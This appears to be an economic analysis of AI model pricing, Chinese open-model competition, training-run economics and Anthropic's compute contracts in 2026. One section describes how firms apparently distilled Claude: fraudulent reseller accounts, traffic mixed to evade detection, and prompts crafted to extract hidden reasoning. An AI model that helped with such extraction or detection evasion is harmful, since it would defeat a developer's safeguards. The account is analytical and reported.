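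Efficiency gains made some of these price cuts possible. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 took less compute to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflected this. OpenAI gave a similar reason for cutting Luna's price by 80%, but the 30% saving in its figures is much too small to explain that cut. The company may have made other savings or accepted less profit. Efficiency alone doesn't explain why either company passed on its savings, which it could have kept if it had no rivals.

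Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* argues that adoption of open or Chinese models did not drive the fall in prices. Ramp, which handles company spending, found in August that 43.8% of American businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Only 3.6% paid for platforms that offer open models, and those platforms sell closed ones too. These figures show that few businesses had switched, but they don't rule out that the threat of switching lowered prices. Developers may cut prices to stop customers leaving, in which case low adoption could mean that the cuts worked.

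### Tokens and spending

Software developers use many companies' models through Vercel's AI Gateway. Vercel's figures show that Chinese models account for most of the tokens but a much smaller share of spending. The table combines Vercel's August report, Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

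| Month (2026) | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 13% | Under 4% | About 61% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |
| September | Over 71% | About 23% | Not given |

In the table, "open" covers only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai each developed and serve directly. The table therefore measures Chinese competition quite directly, but it leaves out other open models, as well as these four companies' models when other companies run them. Vercel also values spending at list prices, so the figures don't reflect discounts.

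A developer's models can be used more even as their share of use falls. Vercel's total tokens grew by 59% in July, so Anthropic's tokens rose by almost half even though its share slipped two points to 29.8%. Google's share fell from 24% to 10.7%, or about 29% fewer tokens, and most of the share it lost went to DeepSeek. Chinese competition reduced the use of Google's models on this platform, but not of Anthropic's.

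OpenRouter's data look similar. Open models have about 60% of its tokens and 26% of its spending, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, whose figures come from OpenRouter's head of insights. But spending also shifted between the American companies. Of the OpenRouter spending that went to either Anthropic or OpenAI, Anthropic's share fell from about 80% at the start of 2026 to about half by September.

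Neither platform is typical of the market. Both serve developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, and YipitData says OpenRouter's users are probably price-sensitive. The figures exclude ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, businesses that buy directly from a developer or through their usual cloud provider, companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, and most users in China.

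Even on Vercel, a model's token share is a poor guide to how many customers use it. No Chinese model was among the ten used by the most teams between mid-August and mid-November, according to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were each used by over 15% of teams. For Chinese models to have most of the tokens but so few of the teams, some customers must use them very heavily.

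### Routing

Many of those customers use routing, which means choosing a model for each task. Software sends easy work to a cheap model and calls a frontier model only when the work is hard or the cheap one fails. For example, a consultant told the Los Angeles Times that he has Claude draw up a research plan and then hands the searches to DeepSeek. Executives told Hindustan Times that routing can cut the cost of some work by up to 95%.

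To compare models for routing, a company needs the cost of a finished task, not of a token. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives it as

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

If one attempt costs $1 and 80% of attempts succeed, each success costs $1.25 on average. The Los Angeles Times cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which a complex task cost $0.03 with V4 Flash and $3.15 with Fable 5. At those prices, even if V4 Flash failed nine times out of ten, each success would cost about $0.30, though someone would have to check the results.

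Routing can take away most of a frontier developer's work. Suppose a company sends 90% of its tasks to a model that costs 1% as much. Its average cost per task falls to about 11% of the old level (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01). If it then runs more tasks, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, the frontier model handles

frontier tasks = 0.1 × 0.11^(−e)

as a multiple of the old number. That comes to about 0.3 at e = 0.5, 0.9 at e = 1 and 2.8 at e = 1.5. Compute would fall less than the number of tasks, because the tasks left for the frontier model are the hard ones.

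Some companies are moving AI work to open models. AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI work on them and aims for 70% within a year, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull'AI open-weight*. Tinder began sending some requests to open models to slow the growth of its AI spending, which rose from a yearly rate of $1 million in January to $10 million in July. Its technology chief said the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were already capable enough for 90% of the company's tasks.

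A developer loses less when customers send work to its own small models rather than a competitor's. OpenAI, for example, suggests having its Sol model plan a programming job and its smaller Luna model carry it out. After Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5, Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, while Opus 5's share rose to 22.5%. More Fable 5 users moved to Opus 5 than to any other model.

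Anthropic had no very cheap model that summer. It has since released Haiku 5.5 at $0.50 per million output tokens, the same price as GPT-6 Luna, according to Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*. That article is an opinion piece that took some of its price data from Google's Gemini. Using low-priced models to keep routine work preserves usage more than income. In early September, OpenAI's Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens on Vercel as its two large models but brought in a ninth as much money.

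### Do cheaper tokens always require more compute?

Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued after K3's release that anything that makes tokens cheaper will increase demand for inference for the foreseeable future, Big Technology reported. The long-run figures seem to support him. Between January 2025 and late September 2026, the average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 to $0.14 per million tokens, while weekly use grew from about half a trillion tokens to 164 trillion. Spending therefore rose about 60-fold even though the price fell 82%.

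Much of that growth would probably have happened without price cuts. If price alone had caused it, e would be about 3.4, which is implausibly high. OpenRouter also gained customers, and models became able to do jobs they could not do before at any price. Software agents now account for about 131 trillion of OpenRouter's weekly tokens, compared with 18 trillion from people. Better models can also use more tokens per request. Vercel found that K3 used about 12 times as many as its predecessor, K2.5.

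The price war provides a test over a shorter period, and the result is less favourable to Levie. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September* reports that growth in token spending by Ramp's customers slowed to that rate from 42% in July. Roytburg reports that the average price they paid per token fell by 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic between 1 August and early September. Since spending was almost flat, token use must have risen roughly enough to offset the lower prices, which implies an e of about 1. The response to price alone was probably weaker, because usage was already growing fast. But summer holidays may have held usage down, and spending grew by 8.9% in the month to 23 October. Customers may also need more than two months to find new uses for cheaper models.

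Some of the fall in price came from customers moving to smaller models, which need less compute per token. Among Ramp's customers, frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. On Vercel in July, changes in the mix of models accounted for the entire fall in the average price. Compute therefore rose by less than tokens, and may hardly have risen at all among Ramp's customers in those two months.

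Caching reduces the computing needed per token. On OpenRouter, models launched in the third quarter of 2026 cache 88% of the tokens that agents send them, compared with 55% for models launched in spring 2025. The share needing full processing has fallen from 45% to 12%, so agents could send almost four times as many tokens without increasing the amount of full processing. Cached tokens still require memory and some computing.

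Levie is right about the general direction so far, but "anything" is too strong. The computing used can fall if greater efficiency lowers prices but customers increase their usage only slightly. A shortage of chips also limits how much usage can rise, and a lower price then leaves more customers waiting instead of increasing the computing done. Hao Yang, head of AI at the software company Splunk, told Higgins that supply constrains the industry more than demand does. Moonshot briefly stopped taking new subscribers after K3's release because it did not have enough chips.

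Even when total demand rises, the developer that cut its prices may not be the one that needs more chips. About two-thirds of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter come from Chinese models, and US companies serve 44% of the tokens that Chinese models process there. These figures suggest that about 18% of all OpenRouter tokens come from Chinese models hosted by US companies. When a customer moves from Claude to one of these models, Anthropic's inference load falls but its fixed contract costs do not. The new host, which may be a cloud provider that also serves Anthropic, needs the chips instead.

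## How rivals affect the size of training runs

When a developer loses customers to a cheaper model, the chips that served them become free for training. Anthropic can make that switch quickly because it runs all its compute as one shared pool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It is less clear whether a larger training run would then be profitable, because a close rival raises the reward for getting ahead, but fast imitation shortens the time in which a run can earn back its cost. The biggest American developers have kept expanding at roughly the pace they had set before DeepSeek's R1. In the one case where a rival seems to have led a developer to train a smaller model than planned, both companies were American.

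### The reward for being ahead

Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues modelled both effects in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). Each industry in their model has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. A firm's reason to innovate is the profit it gains by moving up a step:

gain for a level firm = profit when ahead − profit when level

gain for a firm behind = profit when level − profit when behind

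When firms are level in technology, tougher competition lowers their profits because they undercut each other. Suppose a firm earns 10 when ahead, 4 when level and nothing when behind. A level firm then gains 6 by pulling ahead, and a laggard gains 4 by catching up. If competition cuts the profit of level firms to 1, those gains become 9 and 1, so level firms innovate more and laggards less. More competition therefore speeds up innovation where there was little competition before. Where competition is already fierce, most industries consist of a leader and a laggard with little reason to catch up, so more competition slows innovation. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation in the patents of British companies from 1973 to 1994.

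The theory fits the leading American developers fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level, and their price war gives each more reason to pull ahead. The theory fits Chinese developers less well because it predicts that they would be discouraged, yet they have kept training larger models, probably in part because imitation is cheap. The theory also assumes that a firm can lead by at most one step, which leaves the leader no reason to innovate, whereas a frontier developer can keep extending its lead as long as the extra months ahead earn back their cost.

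### How long a run needs to pay for itself

A training run that costs C and adds m to profit each month pays for itself after C ÷ m months. If a rival matches the model sooner, the run may lose money.

Anthropic's accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it kept 66% of its $16.3 billion revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. That is about $1.8 billion a month, which is a rough ceiling for m. C can be estimated from xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Using the same chip speed, utilisation and rent as the $34 million estimate for Qwen3-Max, Grok 4's run would cost about $1.1 billion. If the final run uses a tenth of all research compute, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, developing such a model costs about $11 billion.

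| Share of Anthropic's margin that depends on the lead | Monthly gain (m) | Months to repay the final run ($1.1 billion) | Months to repay all research compute ($11 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $1.8 billion | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Half | $0.9 billion | 1.2 | 12 |
| A fifth | $0.36 billion | 3.1 | 31 |

Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The final run pays for itself within that time in every row, but total research spending does so only in the first row, which is unrealistic because Anthropic's customers would not all leave on the day a rival caught up. Imitation therefore threatens the return on experiments far more than the return on the final run. The last column is somewhat too pessimistic, though, because experiments also help with later models.

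The two opposed effects fit into one formula. If a lead lasts L months, the most that a developer should pay for it is

(monthly margin when ahead − monthly margin once matched) × L

A shorter lag between a leading developer and its rival does not by itself predict smaller training runs, because the value of the lead also depends on how much the developer would earn once matched. Suppose Anthropic earns $1.8 billion a month when ahead and would earn $0.9 billion a month once a rival seven months behind had caught up. The lead is then worth up to $6.3 billion. If the rival were only four months behind but much cheaper, so that Anthropic would earn just $0.2 billion a month once matched, the lead would be worth about the same, up to $6.4 billion. The $0.9 billion and $0.2 billion figures are invented, and other guesses could make the shorter lead worth more or less than the longer one.

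A close rival makes a long training run less attractive, because the developer can't use the chips for anything else during the run and the model's design gets older. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A developer in a hurry can do the same number of operations in less time by using more chips at once. Pressure to release sooner can therefore increase its demand for chips even if its training runs don't require more operations.

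### How distillation works

The value of L depends partly on how easily others can copy a developer's models. Developers routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate expert models for V4 Pro and distilled them into one, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. Distilling a competitor's closed model is harder because the copier sees only the text the model returns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese companies distilled Claude.

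The developers copying Claude first needed access to it, which Anthropic does not sell in China. They bought access from resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts. In one network, the resellers managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. The developers then chose a narrow skill, such as data analysis, and sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. They collected the answers and, where they could, the reasoning behind them. Developers of closed models usually hide or summarise that reasoning, so DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, how one might have reached a finished answer.

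A rival copying Claude can use its outputs in three ways. It can train its own model to reproduce Claude's answers token by token, have Claude write tasks for its model to practise on through reinforcement learning, or have Claude grade its model's attempts in place of expensive human graders.

Reproducing answers works worst on long tasks. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, explains why. If the copy has a small chance ε of departing from the original's path at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps is

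1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε is 1%, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. After a departure, the copy is in a situation its examples never covered, and it has not learned how to recover. This is a good argument against imitation alone, but a weaker one against the other two methods, in which the copier's model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes.

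Distillation can save a follower experiments and post-training data, but the follower still has to pay for a large pre-training run. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, these would total 34 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pre-trained an earlier model, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

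### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic published its accusations on 23 February 2026. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | Anthropic's grounds for blaming it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and uncontroversial rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Account data led to specific researchers |
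| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Copying can evidently begin within a day of a model's release.

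Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish it. It argued in the same announcement for controls on chip exports to China, which would also hold back its competitors. It later accused Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

The US government made the same accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, sent agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" copying, mostly by groups based in China. On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3 came out, he wrote that Moonshot had developed the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop noted that he did not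 explain how the government knew this.

On 27 July, a spokesperson replied in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not name any of these companies. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing a product on Kimi K2.5, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Moonshot had published that model's weights for others to use.

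The ministry's best argument is the short interval between American and Chinese releases. The 37 days between Fable 5 and K3 were far too few to plan and pre-train a model of K3's size. But they were enough to add Fable's answers to the last stage of post-training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models before that.

Even if Moonshot did distill Fable, that may therefore explain only part of K3's gains. Mowshowitz takes this view and attributes many of the gains to K3's size. He adds that Moonshot would have distilled Claude even if doing so helped only a little, so we could prove it happened and still know little about how much it mattered. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the ranking site Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. According to The Straits Times, Greg Brockman said on 21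 July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, but that OpenAI always monitors for distillation. Taboga reports that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using distilled data.

### The cheap model that was supposed to end the chip boom

In January 2025 many investors concluded that developers would soon need far fewer chips. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, and later reported that the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 cost about $294,000. Taboga compares these figures with Stanford University's estimates of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

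DeepSeek said that the larger figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American developers. Mowshowitz likens this to comparing what one company spends on apples with what another spends on food. If final runs made up the same 9.6–22.6% of research compute at DeepSeek as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, its $5.9 million of final training implies $26–61 million of research compute. DeepSeek was still cheaper on a fair comparison, but by much less. Most of the figures were DeepSeek's own, and later analyses questioned them.

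Share prices fell by similar amounts after R1 and K3, but different companies bore the losses:

| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Z.ai | Not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |

Taboga interprets the first fall as investors expecting AI to need fewer chips, and the second mainly as investors seeing a new competitor to other sellers of Chinese models. Moonshot priced K3 near American models, so its release did not suggest a cheaper way to train. Other events make both falls harder to interpret, especially the second, when the war between the US and Iran flared up again and chip shares were already falling.

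The prediction about chips was wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that data-centre spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' AI spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026.

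Taboga and Axios both call this the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource rises when people can use it more efficiently. That is plausible, but as with token use, it can't be separated in the figures from other causes, such as the extra money from investors. The figures are also a poor guide to training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half.

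### How large the runs are

The usual estimate of the compute in a training run, which *Limite 1B* (2026) applies to several recent models, is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 stands for two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning. The table applies the formula to three Chinese models, using token counts from the Kimi Team and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, and adds two published estimates.

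| Model | Released | Parameters used per token × tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Not given | 5 × 10^26 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 2025 | Not given | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Spring 2026 | 49 billion × at least 32 trillion | At least 9 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 104 billion × 32 trillion (assumed) | 2 × 10^25 |

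The figure for K3 is based on a guess that it trained on about as much text as V4 Pro. If so, Grok 4, released a year before K3, took 25 times as many operations to train. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so K3's run would be about as large as the leading American runs of mid-2023. Yet K3's capabilities were only months behind those of the leading American models. Better methods, published research and distillation must have made up for most of the difference in compute.

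OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable figures. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would now take about 5 × 10^27 operations, but developers don't always follow the trend. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each main GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Another such increase would have meant pre-training GPT-5 with about 10^27 operations, but OpenAI did not train it at that scale. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI was dismayed to find its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. If he is right, a domestic rival helped persuade OpenAI that a bigger pre-training run was the wrong way to compete. However, he does not work at OpenAI, and the company already had its own evidence from o1 and o3 that reinforcement learning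 could improve a model more cheaply.

### Research or customers

A developer can also respond to a rival by giving research a larger share of the chips it already has. Anthropic's spending moved that way, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
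| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The figure in the last row rose from about half the total to two-thirds, while revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says that throughout this period customers wanted more computing than it had. Each dollar it spent on serving them brought in almost $7, so every chip it kept for research meant turning away profitable business. A company might accept that because it fears losing its lead, but it might equally expect better models to sell well whatever its rivals do. The row also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so not all of the increase went to developing models.

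Anthropic does not separate spending on final training runs from spending on experiments. If final runs took a tenth of the combined spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $600 million in six months. By comparison, Z.ai spent $216 million in a year on all its research compute, and MiniMax spent $141 million.

A developer can carry out a large training run without having the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, xAI had computing power equal to about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million. xAI ranked fifth among American developers in computing power, but it had carried out the largest training run with a published estimate.

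### Compute as an advantage

OpenAI's leaders responded to both Chinese releases by stressing compute. In his posts about R1, Altman wrote that "more computing is more important now than ever before" to OpenAI's mission, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025). After K3, Brockman called OpenAI's early spending on compute a "huge advantage". He also pointed out that open-weight models are not free, because running them takes a lot of expensive compute.

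Both men needed investors to believe this. OpenAI was raising money for data centres in 2025 and preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and both would have been much harder if cheap models had made its chips unnecessary. But the company has acted on the claim by planning to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

American developers have more chips than Chinese companies for every use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls the Chinese companies' shortage a huge handicap, which makes it harder to run experiments, train large models and serve customers. But if a training run 25 times as large gives a lead of only about seven months, American developers have to keep spending heavily to stay ahead.

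### Foreign pressure or existing plans

If R1 had made American developers scale up faster, their compute should have grown faster than before. OpenAI's capacity, measured in H100 chips, grew an estimated 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, but the 2025 figure is too uncertain to show that growth accelerated. Epoch AI puts capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million chips, which implies growth of about threefold to nearly sixfold that year.

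The year 2025 is also mostly too early to show R1's effect. Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead. If OpenAI does the same, most of the chips it added in 2025 were on order before anyone outside China had used R1, and orders that R1 prompted would have arrived between January and July 2026. Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much on compute in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. This is close to its average growth since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at about fourfold a year, so there is no sign of a jump. OpenAI's planned tripling for 2026 is no faster than its earlier growth either.

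Pressure from rivals could still have contributed to this steady growth, since American developers have been competing with one another throughout the period. Separating out the effect of foreign rivals would require comparing companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to programmers who can switch to a Chinese model in minutes, while Google earns most of its money elsewhere. If competition from Chinese models increases training budgets, OpenAI and Anthropic should raise theirs by more than Google does after a strong Chinese release, and by more than their own sales growth would explain. Nobody outside the companies has the monthly figures needed to check this.

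Internal plans would be even better evidence. Documents showing that a developer changed the planned size of a run after a foreign release would come close to settling whether foreign competition affects the size of runs, provided they also gave the reason for the change. A developer might shrink a run after reading DeepSeek's papers because it had learned a more efficient method, and it could copy a foreign rival in this way without being under any competitive pressure.

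Developers can reallocate chips much faster than they can buy them, so a reaction to K3 could already have shown up in the share of compute that went to research in autumn 2026. Any extra capacity ordered because of K3 would arrive between July 2027 and January 2028, based on Anthropic's lead times.

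## The computing that developers have contracted to buy

By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute. That is about 13 years of its sales at the third quarter's pace, although payments run until 2045 and almost a quarter of the total is conditional. Anthropic signed most of these contracts before Kimi K3 came out, and it says it signed them to meet customer demand. Cheap foreign models matter more to Anthropic's ability to pay than to its decision to sign, because they can push down its prices but not the amounts it owes.

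### How a compute contract works

A contract states its capacity in chips or in the electrical power they draw. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to take up to a million of Google's chips, known as TPUs, to bring more than a gigawatt online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. Its August 2026 deal with the cloud company Nscale covers about 460 megawatts for six years at $45 billion, CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion* reports. The yearly rent for a gigawatt is therefore

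$45 billion ÷ 6 ÷ 0.46 = about $16 billion

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that a gigawatt of computing capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build, according to The Information. At that price, Nscale would need about three years of rent to recover the building cost, not counting electricity, staff and interest.

Developers' payments rise gradually because chips arrive in batches. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic pays SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company, varying fees as chips arrive and about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

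The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* quotes the company's draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Anthropic can generally leave these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

The SpaceXAI contract is much looser. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during those 90 days. If SpaceXAI cancelled, Anthropic could find the capacity hard to replace.

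Suppliers sometimes fail to deliver. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, wrote on the day of Anthropic's listing that the developer could now end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline for leasing a site. Nscale had not yet found the financing for its own deal.

### Why developers order so early

A data centre can take years to finance and build. Anthropic has begun to commit to buildings before it leases the chips for them, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. This lets it use whichever of four chip families is available when it needs the chips. Some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, with yearly price rises and no cap on fuel costs. Its chip leases from Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, last five years. Anthropic will therefore still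 be paying for some of these sites after it has replaced the chips several times.

Ordering too little computing in advance is expensive. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). If a company orders too much, it must still pay for the idle chips.

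Inventory theory offers a rule for balancing the two mistakes. Suppose a dollar of compute brings in r dollars of revenue when customers use it. A dollar too little then costs the company r − 1 in lost profit, and a dollar too much costs it 1. It should contract for enough capacity to meet demand with a probability of

(r − 1) ÷ r

At Anthropic's return of almost $7 per dollar in the first half of 2026, the rule gives a probability of 86%. If competition halved Anthropic's prices and each token still needed as much compute, the return would fall to $3.50 per dollar and the probability to 71%. If prices instead fell by 80%, the return would be $1.40 and the probability 29%.

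A developer that expects cheap foreign models to hold prices down therefore has a reason to contract for a smaller safety margin of computing. It might still contract for more computing in total, because lower prices also increase demand. The rule also overstates the cost of ordering too much, because it treats spare chips as worthless when Anthropic can use them for research.

### Anthropic's contracts

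The table combines figures from Tom's Hardware and Infobae.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only on a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
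| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only on a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | On a serious breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion of it after the missed deadline |

These seven contracts total about $644 billion. Much of the remaining $250 billion or so is probably for long leases on buildings and power, since Anthropic's payments continue to 2045 and no contract in the table runs past 2036.

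### Why the published totals differ

Between late September and mid-November, newspapers published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments ranging from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. They worked from successive versions of the company's prospectus and counted different things. For example, UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports Fortune's count, which adds an estimate for later capacity to the lowest total. The highest total comes from a 10 November filing, described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

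| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Commitments since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, without cancellable or planned deals | TechCentral.ie |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over seven to ten years | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz |
| $518 billion | Six suppliers named in the September draft | CNA |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
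| $782–807 billion | Nine deals in the October prospectus, including that later capacity | Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases at 30 September | Infobae |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the 10 November filing | Observer |

The $518 billion can be reconstructed from commitments to six suppliers. The September draft listed $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, a total of $413.7 billion. SpaceXAI, at up to $84.5 billion, and the chipmaker AMD, at about $20 billion, bring the total to $518.2 billion. The first four make up about 80% of that, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or owed regardless of use. By October the Microsoft and SpaceXAI contracts had grown, and the total also included Nscale and Lambda.

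Anthropic's commitments could end up below or above the reported $895.4 billion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of that total is for contracts that one side can already end, or that depend on suppliers finding money, sites and permits. Without those contracts, the total is $681.6 billion. The $895.4 billion also excludes an estimated $150–175 billion for deals with no fixed dollar amount.

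### The bill compared with sales

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate. The full commitment equals 13.2 years of sales at that rate, and the $681.6 billion equals ten. (TechCentral.ie also gives a figure of nearly 13 years, but for the $417 billion, because it uses the lower sales of the first half.)

The burden varies a great deal from one period to the next:

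| Period | Amount due | Average per year | Share of sales at the third-quarter rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion | 103% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion | 171% |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion | 44% |

Anthropic couldn't pay for the middle period from its current sales. It spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, Observer reports. At that share, paying $116 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic has forecast $190–200 billion for 2028, so the contracts barely fit its own plan. Sales would have to roughly triple within about two years, which is slower than its recent growth but still very fast for a company of its size.

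Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI costs $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Its entire compute bill for that quarter was about $9.8 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to have signed such a contract unless it expected either to grow rapidly or to be able to leave, and this contract is the obvious one to drop if sales disappoint.

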